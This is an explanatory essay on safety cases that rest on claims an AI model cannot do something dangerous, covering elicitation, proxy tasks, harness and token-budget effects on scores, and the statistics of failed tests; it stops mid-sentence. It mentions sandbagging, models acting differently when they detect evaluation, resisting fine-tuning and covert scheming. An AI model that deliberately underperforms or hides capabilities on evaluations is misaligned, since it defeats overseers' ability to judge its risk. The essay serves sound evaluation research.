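# AI safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do, and how far they can be trusted

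## What is an inability argument, and how does a safety case use it?

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, even with its safeguards removed. Companies that build large AI models relied on this reasoning before anyone wrote it down. They tested a model for a dangerous skill, did not find it, and released the model. In 2024 researchers began to set out the reasoning in full, as part of documents called safety cases.

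A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The practice is much older than modern AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and aviation, railways and makers of self-driving cars have since taken it up. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed it for the most capable general-purpose models. They describe four parts:

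- the scope, which fixes the system and the conditions of its use;
- the objectives, which define "safe enough";
- the arguments that the system meets those objectives;
- the evidence for the arguments.

One objective they offer as an example is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

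### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Inability arguments concern capability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in almost the same words. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that may be fully capable of finding the best way to assign staff to tasks, yet assigns them poorly because it has a bias about age or gender. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This condition matters for safety because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a network has shown a propensity to refuse, but may still be able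 to give the explanation.

Evaluators therefore have to do more than observe how a model happens to behave. They use prompting, tools, more computation or further training to get the model to show the most it can do, which they call elicitation. One success proves that the model has a capability, but a model that fails every test may still have it, because a method the evaluators didn't try might have worked.

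A proxy task is a safe, testable task that stands in for a dangerous one, chosen so that a system that fails it would also fail the dangerous one. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing risk. The simplest safety case would state that a model crosses none of these thresholds. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also justify the thresholds by explaining why a system that stays below them is safe to release.

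### The six premises

The inability argument in its present form comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond, and an inability argument to pointing out that the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the developer shows that effective safeguards would stop a capable system from causing harm (the robber is in jail). In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the system would behave well even though it could do harm (the robber does not steal). They also describe deference, in which people accept a credible AI adviser's word that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues, like Buhl and colleagues, expected developers to start with inability arguments and move on to the other kinds as models grew more capable.

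The standard inability argument has six premises. The table lists them and marks whether each depends on elicitation. A red team, in the first and last rows, is a group whose job is to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

| Premise | Does it depend on elicitation? |
|---|---|
| A red team has identified strategies by which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm if the system were unrestricted | No. It depends on knowledge of threats |
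| A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies | No. It depends on the design of the tasks |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Yes. The failure means only as much as the attempt was worth |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the capability to do the tasks | Yes. This is the elicitation premise itself |
| The system will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it | Partly. Users may get more out of the system later than testers did before release |
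| The red team is competitive with real users, and with the system, at finding harmful strategies | Partly. Finding a strategy includes building better software around the model |

One outcome that Clymer and colleagues want to exclude is an AI system gathering destructive power by itself. It might do this by surviving and copying itself on the internet at a profit until it had built up money. The proxy task for this strategy is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that cannot do this presumably cannot carry out the strategy. For bioweapons, the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of relevant questions. Both arguments require the proxy to be no harder than the dangerous task it stands for. If a system could help a terrorist and still do badly on the questions, a low score would not show that it lacked the ability to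 help.

The red team also fine-tunes the model, because a model may hide an ability that better prompting would have revealed. Team members carry out the proxy tasks themselves, record how they did it, and train the model on the recordings. Clymer and colleagues call this supervised method the gold standard. They would also like developers to try reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but they think a failure there is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because reinforcement learning does not directly encourage a model to explore intelligently.

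Supervised fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability that the model has. The model may be able to do the task in a way that the human demonstrations do not show. The optimisation may go wrong, or the examples may be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist the training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind the method are poorly understood, and the test results depend on those assumptions.

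The last two premises concern what happens after the tests. A model that goes on learning might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and anyone can retrain a model once its developer has published it. Red teams will also miss things, and they are unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. So the developer has to argue either that the model is so far from dangerous that such improvements don't matter, or that the developer can watch for them and withdraw the model in time. Clymer and colleagues rate the whole argument as strong in practicality and potentially strong as evidence, but weak in scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the capabilities the developer needs to show it lacks.

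### A worked example: a novice and a power grid

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this outline into a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. It describes a hypothetical system, so it contains no test results. It uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". An argument here is the reasoning that breaks a claim into more specific claims or replaces it with one that is easier to check. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom. A side-claim states an assumption that a step of reasoning needs, and a defeater is a reason a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

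Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" with a number, because they do not think anyone can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably for frontier AI. They then split cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks that AI might make possible. This step is a decomposition, and its side-claim is that the two groups cover every attack, which is true by definition.

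Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer offers evidence that it will monitor the system after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence directly to a claim, without arguing why the evidence is enough. This branch is also not really an inability argument, because a plan to notice harm and withdraw the system is a safeguard. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters for it: harm may arrive faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

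An inability claim can be properly tested for conventional attacks. The developer draws up risk models, each combining a threat actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "Technical Non-Expert" wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst or an engineer, knows little or nothing about cybersecurity, and has up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation. The claim is that the system cannot "uplift" such a person, meaning raise them to the level of a more capable actor. The next actor on the scale is the "Cybersecurity Apprentice", who may have one to three years of professional experience.

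The developer cannot test this on a working power grid, so it uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player tries to recover a flag, which is a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark the result because the player either recovers the flag or does not. One task might be to identify which file in a program contains a flaw, and another to find the faulty code in that file.

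This step is a substitution that replaces a claim about power grids with a claim about test scores, and it depends heavily on its side-claims. Success at the challenges has to predict success against real infrastructure. The pass mark has to match what an apprentice can do, so evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search to help them. Experiments can supply those baselines, though volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. One of the defeaters is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system happens to do badly.

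Finally the developer runs the tests. An AI agent may attempt the challenges alone or with hints from an evaluator, or volunteers may attempt them with the system's help. If the system does not score above the apprentice baseline on either set, the result supports the claim about the novice, but only with one more side-claim, that the evaluators did not under-elicit the system. Goemans and colleagues name two possible causes of under-elicitation: the evaluators may not have worked hard enough, or the system may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the test). The template offers no evidence for its assumption that there is no other important cause. Records of the elicitation work, independent review and supervised fine-tuning all count as evidence against under-elicitation. Even then a defeater remains, because a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection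 of vulnerabilities that the evaluators never had.

Google DeepMind relied on the substitution step in a published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both great stealth and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that results on proxy tasks indicated the model lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument, as reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that it lacked them in deployment.

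### Why developers test the easiest attacks first

A developer cannot test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore require it to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, where the least sophisticated capabilities are enough to cause harm. They reason that if a system cannot help a data analyst to work like an apprentice, it is unlikely to be a serious concern anywhere else. This approach saves a great deal of work and is probably sound for a weak model.

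The argument assumes that dangerous tasks can be ordered by difficulty, so that a model that fails an easier task will also fail the harder ones. But a task that is hard for people may not be hard for an AI system, and vice versa. The developer must also have found the easiest attacks, but some attack methods are secret for national security reasons.

Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for risk models with unsophisticated actors, because they think testers need only match what those actors could foreseeably do. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the model helps a novice. But a skilled team could get more out of the same model than the novice or the testers did. A safety case can therefore infer that a model would fail at hard attacks from its failure at easy ones only if testers attempted the easy tasks with as much effort as the strongest attacker would.

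Four of the seven people who wrote the template worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute. AISI's commentary on the paper, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. It cautions that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold, even if the model has not crossed it, because the tests may not measure the real danger, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be sandbagging. These problems matter much less when a model is far below the threshold. AISI adds that safety cases for more capable systems will still include inability arguments. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the system cannot cause harm by its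 own intention. The template cannot express a gradual loss of confidence because its claims are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to them in future work.

### How work in 2026 classifies the argument

Feakins and colleagues treat the papers by Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors as the beginning of safety cases for frontier AI, and they criticize the result. In their view, such cases present a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. The criticism applies especially to inability arguments, which consist largely of evidence that testers looked for a capability and did not find it.

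Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and arrived at categories that differ from the original ones. They put inability under "capability-oriented" arguments, which they divide into control arguments, about limits that designers impose from outside, and intrinsic arguments, about limits inside the model. The intrinsic group includes both models that cannot do a harmful thing and models trained to refuse. Clymer and colleagues would count a trained refusal as a matter of trustworthiness. Their division is better for judging inability claims, because a model that refuses may still have the capability, and a user who can fine-tune it may be able to remove the refusal.

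## Why are findings that a model "cannot" so often overturned?

An inability argument depends on findings that a model failed to do something, and a single success with an untried method is enough to overturn such a finding. We can state this asymmetry exactly with some notation.

### The asymmetry in formal terms

Let *m* be a model and *e* an elicitation method. A method here means the whole recipe for a test: the prompts, the tools, any further training, and the amount of computation the model may use. Write *S*(*m*, *e*) for the score that the model gets under that method. The score changes with the method, so a definition of the model's capability has to name a set of methods. Call this set *E*. The model's capability relative to *E* is the best score that any method in the set produces:

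*C*(*m*, *E*) = the maximum of *S*(*m*, *e*) over all *e* in *E*

Testers never try every method in *E*. They try a subset, *T*, and report *C*(*m*, *T*), the best score they saw. This score cannot be higher than *C*(*m*, *E*), so it is a lower bound on the model's capability. The difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50%. Testers need only one method that gets it to 50% to show that it can reach that score, but to show that it cannot, they need to know that every method in *E* falls short. Say the model scores 20% with plain prompts and 35% with tools, and the testers report that it is below the threshold. A year later someone fine-tunes the same model and it scores 60%. The original scores were accurate, but the conclusion was wrong because it covered a method that the testers had not tried.

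Adding a method to *T* can raise the maximum but never lower it, so further testing of the same model can turn "cannot" into "can". Later failures don't undo a genuine success, though a reported success may be spurious, for instance because the model had seen the answers during training. People also keep inventing methods after the tests are over. Even a single method needs repeated trials and a statistical bound, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will usually fail five times in a row.

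A claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete unless it specifies *E*, and the choice of *E* matters as much as the choice of tests. If *E* includes unlimited further training, almost any large model could learn almost any task, so almost no "cannot" claim would be true. If *E* contains only plain prompts, the claim is easy to establish, but a developer learns little from it about what a determined attacker could do. A sensible *E* contains the methods that people with access to the model could find and afford.

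### What the word "can" leaves open

The philosopher David Lewis made the same point about human abilities in "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976). An ape can't speak Finnish, he wrote, but Lewis himself could, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system prevented it. In another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language. Lewis saw no contradiction, because to say that something can happen is to say that it is consistent with certain facts. His speaking Finnish was consistent with the facts about his anatomy, but not with a larger set that included his lack of training.

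Context usually determines which facts count when we say that someone "can" do something. *Contextualism and Ability* states the principle formally: "*S* can do *φ*" is true in a context exactly when *S*'s doing *φ* is compatible with the facts relevant in that context. In doubtful cases, Lewis allowed either choice of facts but insisted that the speaker stick to one.

An AI evaluation also holds facts fixed, such as a limit on computation, a list of tools and a rule about how many answers the model may submit. "The model cannot do the task" may be true relative to those facts, but when someone repeats the sentence without them, readers take it as a fact about the model alone. Lewis accused fatalists of taking facts that people rightly ignore when judging what a person can do, and disguising them as relevant. An evaluator's limit on computation can become part of a claim about a model's ability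 in the same way, usually without anyone intending it.

Lewis also described a sniper, Tom, who has a good rifle, long training and a clear shot at twenty yards, but fails for some ordinary reason, such as a sudden noise. Tom was able to hit his target even though he failed. Success often takes luck as well as ability, and a run of bad luck does not remove the ability.

Lewis's account has a difficulty that matters for testing. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible and offers counterexamples. There is no contradiction in a man speaking Finnish without ever having learned it, so on this reading even his lack of training would not make it true that he can't. The natural repair is to hold fixed the regularities of the world too, including the one that people don't speak languages they have never learned. But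 researchers know few of the regularities that connect a language model's training to its performance, so even a claim narrowed to stated conditions, such as "with these tools and this budget, the model cannot do the task", still needs evidence.

### The same problem in computer security

Security engineers have long faced this asymmetry. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Even after years without a break-in, one may still happen. Herley calls a set "untestable" if nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. The set of systems that will avoid all bad outcomes is untestable, because no observation can rule out a future bad outcome. The set of models that lack a dangerous capability is also untestable, because no observation can rule out that a model has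 the capability.

Herley's main conclusion counts against the critics of safety claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would prove it wrong. "This system is secure" is falsifiable, because a break-in would refute it. "Any system without this countermeasure is insecure" is unfalsifiable, because no observation can show that a system without the countermeasure is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since somebody might guess it tomorrow.

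The same holds for elicitation. A new method can disprove a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability, but no number of failed methods can disprove a critic's claim that a better one would have found it. Herley shows that in security, a new attack can justify adding a countermeasure but no observation can justify removing one, so the list of recommended measures only grows. Requirements for testing AI models could grow in the same way, because each reversal would add a method and no result would justify removing one.

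Critics can make their claims testable by being specific. Herley proves that a claim that some event will occur cannot be falsified unless it gives a time interval. For example, no evidence could refute the claim that somebody will eventually get this model to design a working exploit. If critics instead claim that a competent team could do it within three months for $50,000, such a team could test the claim by trying.

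Herley also distinguishes what can happen from what will happen. If no attack on a system can succeed, none will, but a system that is never successfully attacked may still be vulnerable, because many possible attacks never take place. The inability argument is about what can happen. A model may have a dangerous capability that nobody ever elicits, so overturning a "cannot" finding shows that the safety argument resting on it was unsound, but not that anyone was harmed.

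Engineers can also replace "secure" with a list of goals they can check, such as resistance to certain known attacks. Herley accepts that this makes the claim testable, but an attack the list omits can still break a system that meets every goal. Proxy tasks have the same weakness, since a user may cause harm in a way that none of them represents.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024), a later work in the philosophy of security, takes a more hopeful view of these reversals. It proposes that claims about security should develop as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do, through observations that refute them, and as Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do, through counterexamples. On this view, a reversal is useful because it identifies a condition that the old claim left out and the next one can include. This works only if the original testers recorded their conditions, so that others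 can see which one made the difference.

### From GPT-4 to a survey of enhancements

Evidence that a model was under-elicited has to come from cases where the same model, or at least one built from the same main training run, later did better. Many famous reversals in AI don't meet this standard. In those cases a newer model did something that AI supposedly could not do, but the older model may really have been unable to do it.

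METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. It put together 195 tasks for AI agents, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and questions that required browsing the web. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks when connected to a simple program that let it run commands. With the same program, the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 after further training succeeded on 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

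METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It gave the model better tools for browsing and editing files, adjusted the prompts, and had the model generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about six points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

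Testing only the base model would have badly underestimated GPT-4, but testing the released version would have come fairly close to what METR could get out of it. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model competently to act as an agent. It also listed reasons for doubt. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure may be too low and the gap between the base and released versions too wide. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access might have allowed a larger gain over the released version. The tasks also weren't chosen to represent dangerous capabilities, which a developer is less likely to have already trained a model for.

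A survey from just before this experiment is less reassuring. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of technique for improving a finished model: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and generating new training data. Different techniques help with different tasks, which makes their benefits hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the technique improves a model's score as much as training it with five times the computation would have done. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

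The low cost is the important part for safety, because a group that could never afford to train a leading model may easily afford to improve one. However, the survey is biased as evidence of how often tests mislead. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers mostly publish techniques that worked. The survey therefore shows how large the gains can be, but not how many attempts produced nothing.

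### A benchmark that made models forget

In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 provided an especially clear example of a test setup hiding what a model could do. This benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the organisation ARC Prize consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people took.

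OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report two causes in the harness, the software that passes messages between the game and the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but had to work the game out afresh every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model lost its earliest moves too.

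Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long record with a summary. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). In one of the games, no leading model had solved any level after the first with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

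A developer has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize later measured the effect itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it compares two harnesses on a set of private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

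| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

A careful tester might have tried all six settings in the standard harness, spent about $240,000, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not score above 62.7%. In the notation above, *T* would have contained six methods that differed in one respect and shared the same flaw. Trying many methods does not prevent a false "cannot" if they all hold the wrong thing fixed. A larger budget would not have helped either, because the runs that scored higher cost less.

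In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this model, too, reached its top score only with a provider adapter.

On Lewis's account, "GPT-6 Astra cannot score above 63% on these games" is true relative to a harness that removes its reasoning and false relative to one that keeps it. ARC Prize defends both as measurements. The standard harness compares models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model does with the features its own developer built for it. An inability argument needs the adapter's kind of measurement, because nobody planning an attack would choose software that discards the model's reasoning. Public rankings are designed for comparison, but a developer or regulator may mistake a score in one for the most the model can achieve.

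### Larger token budgets

The best-documented reversals come from letting a model work for longer. Testers commonly limit the total number of tokens a model may read and write during one attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), raising these limits used to mostly add cost and make little difference to results, because older models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. Higher limits began to make more of a difference with models released from November 2025.

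AISI and the company Irregular each tested models from before and during that month on part of their private collections of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which the novice attacker that safety cases usually consider could easily afford.

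AISI also found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Over the range that AISI tested, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop testing.

AISI's later *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds four times in five. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert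 about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

These figures all come from hacking, where extra tokens seem to help a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger token budgets on five benchmarks in other fields. It used the same simple methods throughout and reported the results whether or not the extra budget helped. The table shows the average improvement from exceeding the budget that evaluators normally use, or the top of the normal range.

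| Benchmark | Normal budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
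| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Two of the five benchmarks show a large gain and three show almost none. The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On the two software benchmarks, AISI reports an increase of about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a much smaller gain because they started from limits of 7.3 million and 16 million. The gain from retesting therefore depends heavily on how restrictive the first test was, and a reported gain means little without the starting limit.

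McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores had stopped rising. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the normal budget. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on TerminalBench all six were still improving at 10 million. Scores that were still rising are lower bounds on what the models can do. Levelling off is better evidence of a real limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that other tools, or a different way of dividing up the budget, might still produce gains.

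The scoring was generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and got credit if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts, it was also told after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the danger. Someone attacking a server usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks for an unclear result. AISI likewise suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. If so, a finding that a model cannot hack a certain kind of system is more likely to be overturned by a larger budget than a finding about laboratory biology.

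### How often is "so often"?

These cases show that published scores can fall far short of what a model can do, sometimes by more than half, but they don't show how often this happens. To say that findings of inability are "routinely overturned", we would need to know how many negative findings were tested again on the same model with better methods, and what share of those were overturned. Nobody in this literature has counted how many were retested.

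The known cases are also a biased sample. A reversal is more likely to be reported or published than a second team's failure, even if that team tried harder than the first. People are also more likely to retest results that surprise them. OpenAI looked into its low ARC-AGI-3 score because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. If everyone had expected a low score, it would probably have stood. Herley's asymmetry adds to the bias, because people can observe and date a reversal, but no event ever confirms a correct finding of inability.

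The study by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest to providing a denominator, because they chose the benchmarks before they knew which would respond. But it covers only five benchmarks, and a benchmark is not a finding of inability. AISI's figure of 8% does not settle the matter either, because it is a share of all the tasks in the set, including those the models had already solved with smaller budgets. A share of only the tasks still unsolved at 10 million tokens would be the relevant figure and must be higher, but AISI does not give it.

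A higher score overturns a safety finding only if it crosses the threshold that the finding was about. GPT-4's rise from 30% to 38% would have crossed a threshold of 35% but not one of 80%. In none of these cases did someone show that a model was above a dangerous level of capability after its developer had declared it to be below that level. The hacking results come closest. AISI points out that a success rate of 5% at 2 million tokens might become 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold, but it offers these figures as an illustration, not as results from a particular safety case.

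METR's small final gain is the best counterevidence, because it suggests that most of the elicitation gap closes once a developer has trained a model properly. This is plausible because developers now train models extensively to use tools and finish long tasks, which is much of the work that outside testers would otherwise have to do. But later results limit how widely METR's finding applies. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI's newer models were still improving at a hundred times that budget. The choice of harness also moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, even though the model was thoroughly trained.

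These results are compatible because the test conditions differed. OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded it. METR tested the released GPT-4 in conditions much closer to those it was trained for, and further effort added little. A large gap therefore seems most likely when a test gives a model less to work with than its developer's own products do, when the budget runs out while the model is still making progress, or when nobody has trained the model for the task. Developers often haven't trained models for dangerous tasks, because they have little commercial reason to. The results also depend on the model having tried. If a model deliberately underperformed, the gap could be any size, and none of these experiments would reveal it.

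The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It came out of a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds that the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. This judgement concerns the strength of the tests, so it would hold even if negative findings were rarely overturned. Even if most of them were correct, a developer would still have trouble telling which ones.

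To estimate reliably how often negative findings are overturned, someone would have to sample past ones without regard to how plausible they look and retest the same models with current methods. Evaluators could do this for models that are still available, but if a developer has withdrawn a model, only the original results remain.

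## How much do failed tests prove?

One success can overturn any number of failures, but the failures can still be good evidence. Someone who searches every drawer of a desk for a passport and doesn't find it has good evidence that the passport is not in the desk. Some people nonetheless conclude that failures prove nothing, usually citing the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made the title of a 1995 paper on medical statistics. The slogan is a useful warning, but it is wrong as a general rule. According to *Replication of null results*, it has since become a mantra in medicine, though many researchers still read a non-significant result as evidence that a treatment has no effect.

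### When absence of evidence counts

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" using the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Sober's main example is the search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one is evidence that the species share an ancestor, because a find is more probable if they do. A failed search is then less probable if they do, so it must be at least slight evidence against a shared ancestor. That evidence may be weak, because few animals leave fossils and the search would probably have failed either way.

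In extreme cases, a failed search may provide no evidence that the thing sought is absent. A net with large holes catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any.

The same reasoning applies to a failed capability test. Let *π* be the probability that a model has the capability, as judged before the test, and let *d* be the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Assume that the test never reports a capability that the model lacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability after it fails the test is:

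*π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*)

Suppose *π* is 30%, so that 300 of 1,000 models have the capability. A test with an 80% chance of revealing it detects 240 of them and misses 60. The 700 models without the capability also fail, so about 8% of the 760 models that fail have it. A test with a 40% chance of revealing it misses 180, so about 20% of the 880 models that fail have it.

| Chance that the test would reveal the capability | Probability that the model has it, after a failure |
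|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the developer elicited the model's abilities. Two developers can both report that the model failed, even though one has learned a great deal from the test and the other almost nothing.

The starting probability matters too. If a new model is more capable than its predecessors and evaluators put the chance that it has the capability at 60% before testing, failing the 80% test lowers that chance to 23%, instead of 8%. A developer that repeats the same tests on increasingly capable models gets less assurance each time, even if every model fails.

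### Measuring the chance of detection

Evaluators rarely know *d*, but they can estimate it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, which is a reference model already known to have the capability. Evaluators run their whole procedure on this model and use the rate at which it brings out the capability as their estimate of *d*. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The estimate will be too high if the capability is easier to bring out in the reference model than in the model under test, or if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

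Kaur adds a second rate, the chance that the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model. This matters when dangerous and acceptable models both sometimes produce harmful output and differ only in how readily they do it. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 5%. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 22%. Developers often report how frequently an attack works, but readers cannot tell from that figure alone which case applies.

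### The zero-success bound

Testers usually run many attempts, so they can also put a limit on how often the model succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out a given *p* at 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which requires
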